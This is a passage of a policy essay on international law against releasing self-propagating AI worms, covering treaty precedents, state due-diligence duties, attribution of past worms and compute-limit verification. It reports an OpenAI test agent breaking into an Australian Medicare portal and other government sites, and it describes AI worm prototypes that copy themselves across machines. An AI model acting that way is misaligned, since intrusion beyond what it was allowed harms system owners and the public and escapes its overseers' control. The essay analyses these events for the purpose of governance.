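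Biological weapons also require physical materials. A state needs dangerous strains, equipment for growing them and ways of spreading them without infecting its own workers. Governments can control exports of some of these items, and a large programme needs buildings and staff who may reveal it. Even so, the Soviet Union hid its programme for years. A few people with rented computers and an open-weight model could build an AI worm, so a ban on building one would be even harder to enforce than the ban on biological weapons.

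The two technologies also develop at very different speeds. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) says that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Anthropic's models took nine months to go from nearly always failing Palisade's copying test to usually passing it, whereas the Convention's review conferences are five years apart. The chair of its working group warned in August that some decisions might have to wait until 2032 unless next year's conference could put them into effect immediately.

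The general purpose criterion partly addresses this problem, because it does not need updating whenever somebody invents a new method. Procedures for checking compliance become outdated sooner, since inspectors trained to recognise today's AI worms might not recognise those of 2031.

### Whether a ban on worms could do without verification

CBW Events argues that the Convention has been an underlying success and played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading to many countries, as commentators had feared they would. The weapons' own drawbacks probably also limited their spread. The Convention gave states a clear rule, and even the Soviet government lied to avoid being seen to violate it, but the rule did not stop the Soviet Union from building the weapons.

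An unverified promise is safest for a state that would keep it even if a rival cheated. Nixon's decision met this condition, since he renounced biological weapons before any treaty required the Soviet Union to do the same, and American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A ban on releasing worms meets it fairly well in peacetime. A rival's secret worm would be dangerous, but a state can protect itself with patches and backups, which the ban would not restrict, and having its own worm would not protect it. The condition is harder to meet in a war, when a government may believe that its enemy is about to release a worm and that it will lose the chance to strike if it waits.

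The Soviet violation also involved secretly making and storing weapons, which a ban on release would allow. The Soviet programme is therefore strong evidence against an unverified ban on cyber weapons in general, including Cirenza's proposal if it had no inspections. The programme is much weaker evidence against a ban on releasing worms.

Sverdlovsk is a more troubling precedent, because there the evidence did get out. Everyone knew which country the outbreak was in, and the argument was about its cause. With a worm, by contrast, victims in many countries would have copies showing how it spread, but they might not be able to prove who sent it. A government could still deny responsibility for as long as the Soviet government denied the leak.

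States would therefore need an agreed way to investigate an outbreak, even if they never inspected one another's arsenals. The older ban on use has such a procedure. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological or chemical weapons without a Security Council vote, although the experts still need permission to enter the country. Some delegates in Geneva have begun to wonder whether another forum might work better than the Convention. CBW Events considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, partly because investigations of alleged use would fit there. The Convention's history supports a ban on releasing worms that does not require inspections of what states possess, but it also suggests that the investigators should be in place before the first accusation.

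## Duties of states over malware launched from their territory

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, so a ban on releasing worms needs a way to reach people outside government, such as the student who wrote the Morris worm and the criminal group that made Conficker. International law already gives states a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps against harm to other states from their territory. This duty covers harm that a government did not cause but could have stopped.

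### The mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters off the island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* held Albania responsible anyway, because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The judges relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

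The judges accepted indirect proof of what a government knew, because a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another country, but they did not assume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so they concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. *Corfu Channel Case*, a law-journal note from the time, records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this point. It adds that the court also blamed Albania for not trying to find and punish the minelayers.

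The court considered what Albania could have done if it had learned of the mines only at the last moment. Albania might not have had time to issue a general notice to shipping, but it did have time to warn the warships, which its lookouts had reported almost two hours before the first explosion.

### Knowledge, serious harm and feasible measures

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies this duty to hacking in Rules 6 and 7. Rule 6 requires a state not to let anyone use its territory, or computer systems it controls elsewhere, for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for those states. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such an operation.

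The duty applies once a state knows about the malware. The Tallinn experts also included cases in which it should have known, so a government cannot avoid the duty by leaving a clear warning unread. The harm must be serious, but the experts set no exact threshold. Major economic disruption can qualify even without physical damage. A state must do what is reasonably feasible with its resources, but it has not broken the rule if those efforts fail. The experts did not think the rule obliges states to monitor their networks or to prevent attacks they do not yet know about.

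One of the eleven norms that UN government experts agreed in 2015 says that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. Taken literally, this leaves out most worms released by private actors, because only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act. The drafters evidently intended a broader meaning, since guidance that a later expert group added in 2021 mentions non-state actors and attacks that only pass through a country. A ban could avoid the problem by referring to harmful operations instead of wrongful acts.

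### Which states regard the duty as law

Costa Rica, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland treat due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence*, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm. In 2021 the United States said it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal obligation.

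Australia is harder to classify because its position, first published in 2017, is that a state "should" take reasonable steps if it knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory and can end it. The count may also change as more governments publish their views. ComplexDiscovery, a trade site, reports that 17 NATO members had issued national positions by early 2026.

Whether due diligence is a binding rule or a voluntary norm affects how a victim state may respond to a breach. Mačák, in *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* (2017), explains that a state incurs legal responsibility for violating a binding rule but not for ignoring a norm. France holds that a breach of due diligence can justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that a victim may use to make the other state comply. It does not accept that a state's failure to stop a private group entitles the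 victim to use force. Britain treats due diligence as a voluntary norm, so on its own reading it could protest about a breach but not use countermeasures.

### The first two days of a worm

Suppose a private group releases a worm from a server in its home country, and the number of infected machines doubles every three hours. Vulnerable machines remain plentiful for the first two days.

| Hour | Infected machines | What the home state knows | What it can still do |
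|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing | Seizing the server would end the outbreak, but the state has no reason to look |
| 12 | 16 | Nothing, though the company renting out the server has a complaint about odd traffic | Seizing the server would leave 15 copies running |
| 24 | 256 | A foreign emergency team has emailed its counterpart with the server's address | Check the report and preserve the evidence |
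| 30 | 1,024 | Its own experts have confirmed the report | Disconnect machines, warn other states and look for the group |
| 48 | 65,536 | The outbreak is in the news | Mostly help with repairs, unless the police have found a way to stop the worm |

The state's duty probably begins between hours 24 and 30. The complaint at hour 12 doesn't trigger it, because the hosting company's knowledge is not the state's. The government may first check an email from abroad, since it might be mistaken or malicious, but a state that waited a week to open the email should have known about the malware.

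A sensible reading of the duty would count the harm that the worm is likely to do if nobody stops it. At hour 30, the worm may have caused only a nuisance, such as a thousand infected office computers, and a government that judged only the damage so far could argue that the duty had not begun.

By then, action inside the home country achieves little by itself. If a tenth of the infected machines are there and the government disconnects them all, the other nine-tenths make up the loss in

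3 hours × log₂(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.46 hours

or about 27 minutes. The government can help more by sharing what it learns. Its police can take a clean copy of the worm from the group's server and send it to other countries, so that owners can close the openings it uses. If the worm accepts a signed stop order, the police may also find the key. Albania's main duty in 1946 was likewise to warn, although a mine stays where it is. A warning about one method of attack would be worth less against an AI worm that can switch to another.

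Governments of third countries have the same duty over infected machines in their territory. The Tallinn experts applied it even to a state that an operation only passes through, if that state knows of the operation and can stop it. A country whose computers are attacking others is more closely involved than a transit state, even though the computers' owners are victims too.

Seriousness should be judged by the harm of the whole outbreak, with each government responsible for what it can reasonably do about its share. If the 65,536 machines at hour 48 were spread evenly over 150 countries, each country would have about 440, and measuring seriousness separately for each country would let every government say that its own share was minor. A poor country with a small emergency team might meet the duty by passing warnings on. A government could also reasonably leave some infected machines running,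 such as those that monitor patients in intensive care.

Some countries could do much more than others against an AI worm like the Toronto design, in which a few captured machines with graphics processors run the model that does the planning for the rest. If most of those machines were in one country's data centres, that country could disconnect them and slow the worm everywhere until the worm set up its model somewhere else.

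If a state has a duty to act only once it knows about a worm, the duty begins after the easiest chance to stop the worm has passed. Such a rule also gives governments some reason not to look for worms. The "should have known" standard weakens that incentive, but a government with no obligation to monitor can often say truthfully that it had no warning.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

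An incident in Australia shows how long it can take a government to learn what a company knows. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal with aggregate figures from the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had told the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

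The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or set up continuing access.

The agent did not self-propagate. No account describes it installing a copy of itself, or anything else that could spread, so a ban on releasing worms would not have covered the intrusion.

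| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
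| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of old test and training runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face in July. It attributed the delay in reporting the intrusion to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that it would have been better to pass on partial information sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

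Australia was responsible for part of the delay. The portal went offline about 135 hours after OpenAI's email. In that time, a worm doubling every 30 hours, roughly the Toronto worm's slow pace, would turn one copy into about 23, and WannaCry spread far faster. Staff would presumably have responded faster to an attack in progress than to an old incident they had rated low-impact, but only once they had read the email.

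### What the United States owed Australia

If the agent ran on computers in the United States, the duty as it stands probably required very little of the US government. There is no public evidence that the government knew of the intrusion in June, and OpenAI itself apparently did not. The Hugging Face attack later gave officials good reason to think that OpenAI's agents might have broken into other systems, but that general suspicion did not amount to knowledge of a particular operation.

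The operation had ended by the time OpenAI recorded the incident, but the flaw in the portal was still open, so a warning would have been useful. If the US government had known about the flaw in August, Australia could have argued, based on the reasoning in the Corfu case, that the US should have passed the information on.

The published evidence of harm also falls far short of the serious consequences that Rule 6 requires. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the intrusion "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

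Feasibility would have been the easiest element to meet, because the US government can act quickly against an AI company. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes an American export-control order that required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. A government with that power could also require a company to report an intrusion.

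Later findings have not changed this assessment much. In September Australian ministers said the agent's visits to three other government websites looked normal. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Australia has not released its full review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

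### Duties that begin before the harm

Under international law on pollution, a state's duty can begin before any harm occurs, once the state knows that an activity is risky. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a state must have the environmental effects assessed before it allows a project that may cause significant harm across a border. A comparable duty for AI agents could require governments to license the riskiest tests, set containment standards for them and make companies report escapes.

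Incident reporting is the measure closest to becoming law in Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to disclose immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. The government expects to introduce an AI bill in early 2027.

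If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have heard by 15 August, at least 26 days sooner than it did. The rule would not have helped during the first 54 days, before OpenAI noticed the intrusion. A reporting duty therefore needs a matching duty to monitor what agents do during a test, and an address for reports that somebody checks at all hours.

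Containment standards could have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI gave an agent without the usual safeguards access to the open internet and asked it a question it could not fully answer from public data. A standard could have required the company to limit the agent to approved websites, or to have someone monitor it who could stop it after the first refusal. Licensing would go further by requiring approval before a test began, which would be reasonable for tests of programs built to spread but a heavy burden for ordinary research.

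These measures work best on companies that a regulator can find, because criminals using open-weight models will not apply for licences. The duties would also fall most heavily on the United States, where many leading developers are based. It has shown little enthusiasm for international rules on AI in cyberspace. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the United States and Israel opposed detailed discussion of AI threats in the UN's cyber talks.

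States have accepted a duty to give early warning after a disaster showed the need for it. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant until Sweden detected the fallout. Five months later states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Mačák cites nuclear safety as an area where governments moved from non-binding norms to binding law. An AI worm might prompt governments to do the same, but it would be better to agree on contact points before that happens.

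### Reaching people a treaty does not bind

A ban on releasing worms could include a clause requiring each member to make such a release a crime, investigate reports from other members, and help stop an outbreak that begins on its territory. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly requires members to prohibit and prevent the banned acts anywhere under their control. The clause would settle whether the duty is binding, but only for treaty members. It would need to cover careless tests as well as deliberate attacks.

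Existing criminal law does not always cover such tests. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says it did not intend the intrusion. The Australian review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model which does harm, if it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This offence would suit the Medicare case. For a worm built on an open-weight model, it should also apply to whoever ran the program, because the developer may have had no part in releasing the worm.

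The duty would also help victims when a government hides behind a supposedly private group. It is often hard to prove who released a worm, but in the Corfu Channel case the ICJ held Albania responsible without deciding who laid the mines. A victim could likewise hold a state responsible by showing that the worm came from its territory, that the government knew, and that it did too little. Governments do not watch their networks as closely as Albania watched the channel, so a court would have less reason to infer knowledge from the launch alone. Repeated warnings without a reply, or a refusal to question known suspects, would be much better evidence.

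The treaty's due diligence clause would not bind states that did not join. If due diligence is already part of customary international law, as France and the Netherlands maintain, it applies to them anyway. That matters most for countries that tolerate criminal hackers as long as the hackers' targets are foreign. But a government that rejects the duty, or denies knowing about the malware, can be held accountable only if other states are willing to penalize it.

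## Detecting violations of a ban and of capability limits

Other states can penalise a government over a worm only after somebody has found the worm and traced it. Supporters of a ban expect worms to be easy to find, because a spreading program has to reach machines its sender does not control. Investigators then have to show that the program spread, that it did so by itself, that its design broke the rule, and who released it. Past worms gave them good evidence on the first three points but much poorer evidence of who released them.

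### How visible a worm is

The more machines a worm infects, the more people have a chance to notice it. Suppose that each infected machine has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading somebody to discover the worm. With *n* infected machines, the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

The more machines a worm infects, the more likely it is to be discovered. If each infected machine independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the worm, a rate invented for illustration, the chance of discovery would be 0.5% for 50 machines and about 10% for 1,000. For 100,000 machines, about as many as Stuxnet reached, discovery would be practically certain. Stuxnet's history fits this pattern. The aggressive version of March 2010 came to light within three months, while the first version, which hardly spread, escaped public notice for years.

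Propagation is easy to detect when a worm spreads widely or does immediate damage, such as wiping disks, which victims almost always notice. It is hardest to detect when a spying program infects a few dozen well-chosen machines, which is how a careful state would prefer to use one.

Analysts who have a copy of an ordinary worm can usually establish that it spreads by itself, because they can find the code that picks the next machine and installs the program there. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran did this for the first two versions of Conficker in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*. They could explain the worm's inner workings, but they wrote that the purpose of the millions of infected machines had "yet to be fully understood". Their analysis was enough to show that Conficker would have broken a ban on propagation, but the worm had hardly any payload to judge under a rule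 about payloads. Checking a worm's design adds little work, because analysts already take malware apart after an attack to look for its source, as Kaminska and colleagues note.

### From release to attribution

The table gives the first formal attribution by a government outside the country under attack. Officials sometimes assigned blame earlier. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, and a British minister blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017.

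| Worm | Release | Discovery | Formal public attribution | Time from discovery to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | June 2009 (an earlier version existed by 2007) | 17 June 2010 | None; press reports in June 2012 named the United States and Israel | – |
| Conficker | 21 November 2008 | 21 November 2008 | None by January 2011; later accounts blame Ukrainian criminals | – |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Same day | North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 221 days |
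| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Same day | Russia, 15 February 2018 | 233 days |
| Olympic Destroyer | 9 February 2018 | Same day | Russia, 19 October 2020 | 983 days |

Defenders noticed four of the five worms on the day they appeared, but discovery is harder than this suggests because a list of famous worms leaves out any that nobody has found. The delays in the last column are a better guide, since governments took at least seven months to name anyone responsible even though all five worms received intense attention.

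### Conficker and the missing author

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft patched the flaw that Conficker would exploit, and the worm appeared 29 days later. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how security companies, academics and the organisations that run internet addresses worked together against it.

Each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for new instructions. Researchers worked out the formula for generating the addresses, so the group could register or block them before the worm's author used them. In early 2009 the author released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries, which it largely did. A year after the release, between 5 and 13 million computers were still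 infected, but the author had not been able to use most of them.

The Conficker Working Group learned much about the worm but very little about who wrote it. The first version avoided computers with Ukrainian keyboards, which suggested an author in Eastern Europe. The second version used a cryptographic method published barely two months earlier, so the author evidently followed current research. Thousands of people would have fit that description, and some analysts suspected a state. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group considered its inability to identify the author a key failure, but its failure to clean up the infected machines a worse one.

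A worm's sender becomes harder to find as the worm spreads, even though the worm itself becomes easier to notice. An expert quoted in eWeek's *Conficker* explains why worms are so hard to trace. An intruder who breaks into one company has a fairly direct connection to the victim, but the author of a worm may never contact it again after its release. Any later commands can pass through other victims' computers in several countries, and by the time the police have a court order for one of those computers, the evidence may be gone.

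The Conficker botnet produced only one small fraud, in which infected computers displayed warnings urging their owners to buy fake antivirus software. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, notes that the journalist Mark Bowden published an explanation for the botnet's limited use in 2019, more than ten years after the worm's release. A punishment that came that late would deter few people.

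### Olympic Destroyer and the forged clue

A worm began wiping the organisers' computers on 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It disrupted the official website and the stadium's wireless network. Like NotPetya, it stole passwords from each machine and used them to log in to others with ordinary Windows tools. Within days, analysts had described both the damage and how the worm spread.

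Security companies could not agree on who was behind the Olympic Destroyer malware, which resembled North Korean, Chinese and Russian malware. The most precise clue was a hidden record, left by Microsoft's programming software, of the tools used to build the program. It exactly matched the record in malware from Lazarus, the North Korean group usually blamed for WannaCry.

Kaspersky's researchers then compared the record with the rest of the program and found that the attackers had used newer tools than the record listed. The attackers must therefore have copied the record from the North Korean malware to mislead investigators. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya.

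The forgery misled attribution because the attackers could change the record without affecting how the worm ran. They could not fake the code that stole passwords and installed copies, because the worm needed that code to spread. Evidence that a program broke a ban on propagation is therefore much harder to forge than evidence about its sender.

### What an AI agent changes

Every copy of an ordinary worm attacks in much the same way, so once an antivirus company has seen the attack at one customer, it can write a signature (a pattern that identifies the malware) and search for it elsewhere. An AI worm might enter one machine through a flaw in a web application and the next with a reused password. Two victims who compared their records could easily conclude that unrelated hackers had broken in, so it would be less certain even that something had spread. The Toronto prototype did leave common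 traces, such as login keys it added to captured machines, but Guan and colleagues had not built it to hide.

Some AI worms also carry a model file, which an ordinary worm doesn't. The larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues used in the Palisade tests is roughly 30,000 times the size of WannaCry's main file. If the same model file turned up on several hacked machines, investigators could use it to link intrusions that otherwise looked separate, although many innocent users would have that file too. Most copies of a worm like the Toronto one would leave no such file, because they use a model running on another machine.

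The instructions could be even better evidence. In Palisade's chain across four countries, each agent passed the original prompt to the next copy. An investigator who found the same text on several machines could read a plain-English order to break into a server and set up another copy, which would help establish how the program spread and what its operator wanted. An attacker could encrypt the prompt, but the model would still have to receive it in readable form, so investigators might recover it from the memory of a running machine.

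It may also become harder to tell a worm from an agent that a person directs. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Guan and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operations, while people intervened at only four to six decision points in each campaign. People chose the targets, so the draft ban would not have covered the campaign, but a victim would see much the same rapid, automated activity from a worm. Anthropic had records of the campaign because the attackers used its service, but no company keeps such records for a downloaded model. To prove self-propagation, investigators would have to find an infected machine that had attacked others.

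Self-propagating agents would probably weaken attribution most. Investigators often connect attacks through reused code and other habits of the people who wrote it. If a model writes the code on each machine, many of those habits come from the model, which anyone may be using. An agent could also plant a different false clue on every machine it entered, whereas the makers of Olympic Destroyer forged one record. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, who expected even short periods of autonomy to create new problems for attribution. They also thought that attackers had so far used AI mainly to improve familiar methods.

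Long chains of copies add to the difficulty. The Toronto worm reached about five generations in an average run. If investigators could recover usable records from 80% of the machines, their chance of following one fifth-generation copy back through five machines would be

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

Investigators could try tracing back from other copies, but every chain of infection leads through the same few early machines, so an attacker who erased the records on those machines would break all the chains.

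Guan and colleagues point out that current AI worms are slower than worms with ready-made exploits, which gives defenders more time to detect them. The researchers expect that time to shrink as models and hardware improve.

### When discovery comes too late

Detecting a worm after its release cannot prevent the first infections, and it prevents little of the damage if the worm spreads quickly. Hospitals had already lost access to their files by the time WannaCry became publicly known. Detection helped more with Conficker, because the worm spread first and then waited for instructions, which gave defenders time to cut it off from its author.

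For worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, the main value of detection is that it might discourage the next sender. That requires a convincing attribution and a response that hurts. Governments formally named a state for three of the five worms in the table. Suppose that a government expects the same 60% chance of being named, followed by a 50% chance of a serious response:

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

A potential violator that expected a 30 percent chance of being penalized would treat a $10 billion penalty as an expected cost of $3 billion. Five cases are far too few to establish the real chance, and the calculation leaves out delays in imposing penalties. The European Union first imposed sanctions over WannaCry and NotPetya in July 2020, three years after the attacks.

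Governments also find it hard to share their evidence. Some of the best evidence about a sender comes from intercepted messages or from computers that an intelligence agency has broken into, and publishing it would reveal how the agency works. If the government withholds it, other countries have to accept the conclusion on trust. An international team could determine how a worm worked from copies supplied by victims, but it would often depend on national agencies to identify the sender.

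### Inspecting computer chips

A capability limit is meant to work before there is an attack to attribute. One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants governments to stop companies from building AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Worms are a side issue for them, but their draft spells out what verification would involve.

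The draft forbids training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Below 10^22, they could train freely. Some models that anyone can already download were trained with more FLOP than the upper limit allows, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24.

To enforce this, a coalition led by the United States and China would first locate the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence. It would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to large computing sites to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They could also demand to inspect suspected hidden sites.

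Nobody could keep more computing power outside the monitored sites than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training uses half of that, 16 chips manage 8 × 10^15 a second, and the time they need to reach each threshold is

10^22 / (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

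10^24 / (8 × 10^15) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

A small hidden group of chips could therefore break the rule on approval fairly quickly, but it would need years to carry out a forbidden run.

The draft also restricts research, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year. After a little over four years at that rate, training that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22, and nobody would have to report it. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only known methods. States that broke the agreement, or stayed outside it, could face export controls, sanctions and eventually action to disrupt their projects.

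A major advantage of a capability limit is that inspectors can enforce it before the model exists. A large training run occupies a building full of chips, and if inspectors stop it, the model can't be used to direct a worm and nobody has to trace the worm's sender afterwards.

Almost none of this would apply to the Toronto worm. Its model was already public and ran on a single graphics processor, well below the limit of 16. The draft deliberately lets people keep using existing models, and developers could improve those models without coming near the thresholds. Guan and colleagues cite an experiment in which eight hours of training on one H100 improved a mid-sized model's performance by more than 40%. On the assumptions above, that is about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, or one 700th of the amount at which monitoring would begin.

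Scher and colleagues write that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, and that this would require more intrusive measures. A limit on training could still slow the arrival of more capable worms, but it would do very little about worms that existing models can already direct.

### The lesson of the seven inspections

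In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also learn military secrets. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws three warnings for an agreement on AI training from these and other arms talks.

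He warns that inspectors cannot easily check compliance without learning secrets. An inspector who examines a data centre to measure one training run may discover how a company builds its models or which chips the armed forces use. Better technology does not remove the problem, because software that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including records a rival has stored for years. Governments must also decide how much remaining doubt to accept, and they cannot settle that by measurement. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat and demand stricter checks.

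Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads states to restrict access, restricted access leaves more doubt, and the doubt leads to demands for more access. He proposes monitoring that reveals only the facts needed to judge compliance, and that both sides test together before they negotiate. But he doubts that anyone can yet do this reliably against a hostile state. He also writes that if inspectors detect a training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

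A ban on release avoids much of the conflict over inspectors' access, since the evidence is on the victims' machines. But governments may be reluctant to prove who sent the worm, because their best evidence may expose their own spying. They would also have to agree on how certain they must be before responding, a question as political as the number of inspections was in the 1963 nuclear test ban talks.

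Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. They also argue that AI leaves nothing useful to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change visible to an inspector. They disclose that Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section that contains this argument.

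Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot judge a model's use by counting chips. But training a large model requires a lot of equipment and electricity, so Scher and colleagues would inspect the training. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of denying chips to China depends on tracking the same equipment. They report that Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and that Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Leaks like these already weaken export controls, as they would a treaty.

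Secret cheating is less of a concern for a ban on releasing self-propagating agents than for a ban on training models. China could train a forbidden model in secret and benefit from it for years without other countries noticing. It could also build a worm in secret, but to use it, China would have to put copies on other people's machines, where somebody might find them. Even then, China could deny having released the worm, and a government that had kept to the ban might have no agreed way to respond.

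The table compares the two kinds of rule, using Scher and colleagues' draft as the example of a capability limit.

| | Ban on releasing worms | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators check | Malware and records on victims' machines | Chips, electricity use, training runs and research |
| When they check it | After release, from hours to years later | Before and during training |
| Who does the checking | Antivirus companies, victims and emergency teams; intelligence agencies look for the sender | International inspectors and national intelligence agencies |
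| What escapes | Quiet worms on a few machines, and senders who erase or forge evidence | Models already public, small training runs, hidden chips and the software around a model |
| What enforcement needs | Convincing attribution, and states willing to penalise the sender | Access to computing sites, nearly worldwide membership, and the power to stop a run |
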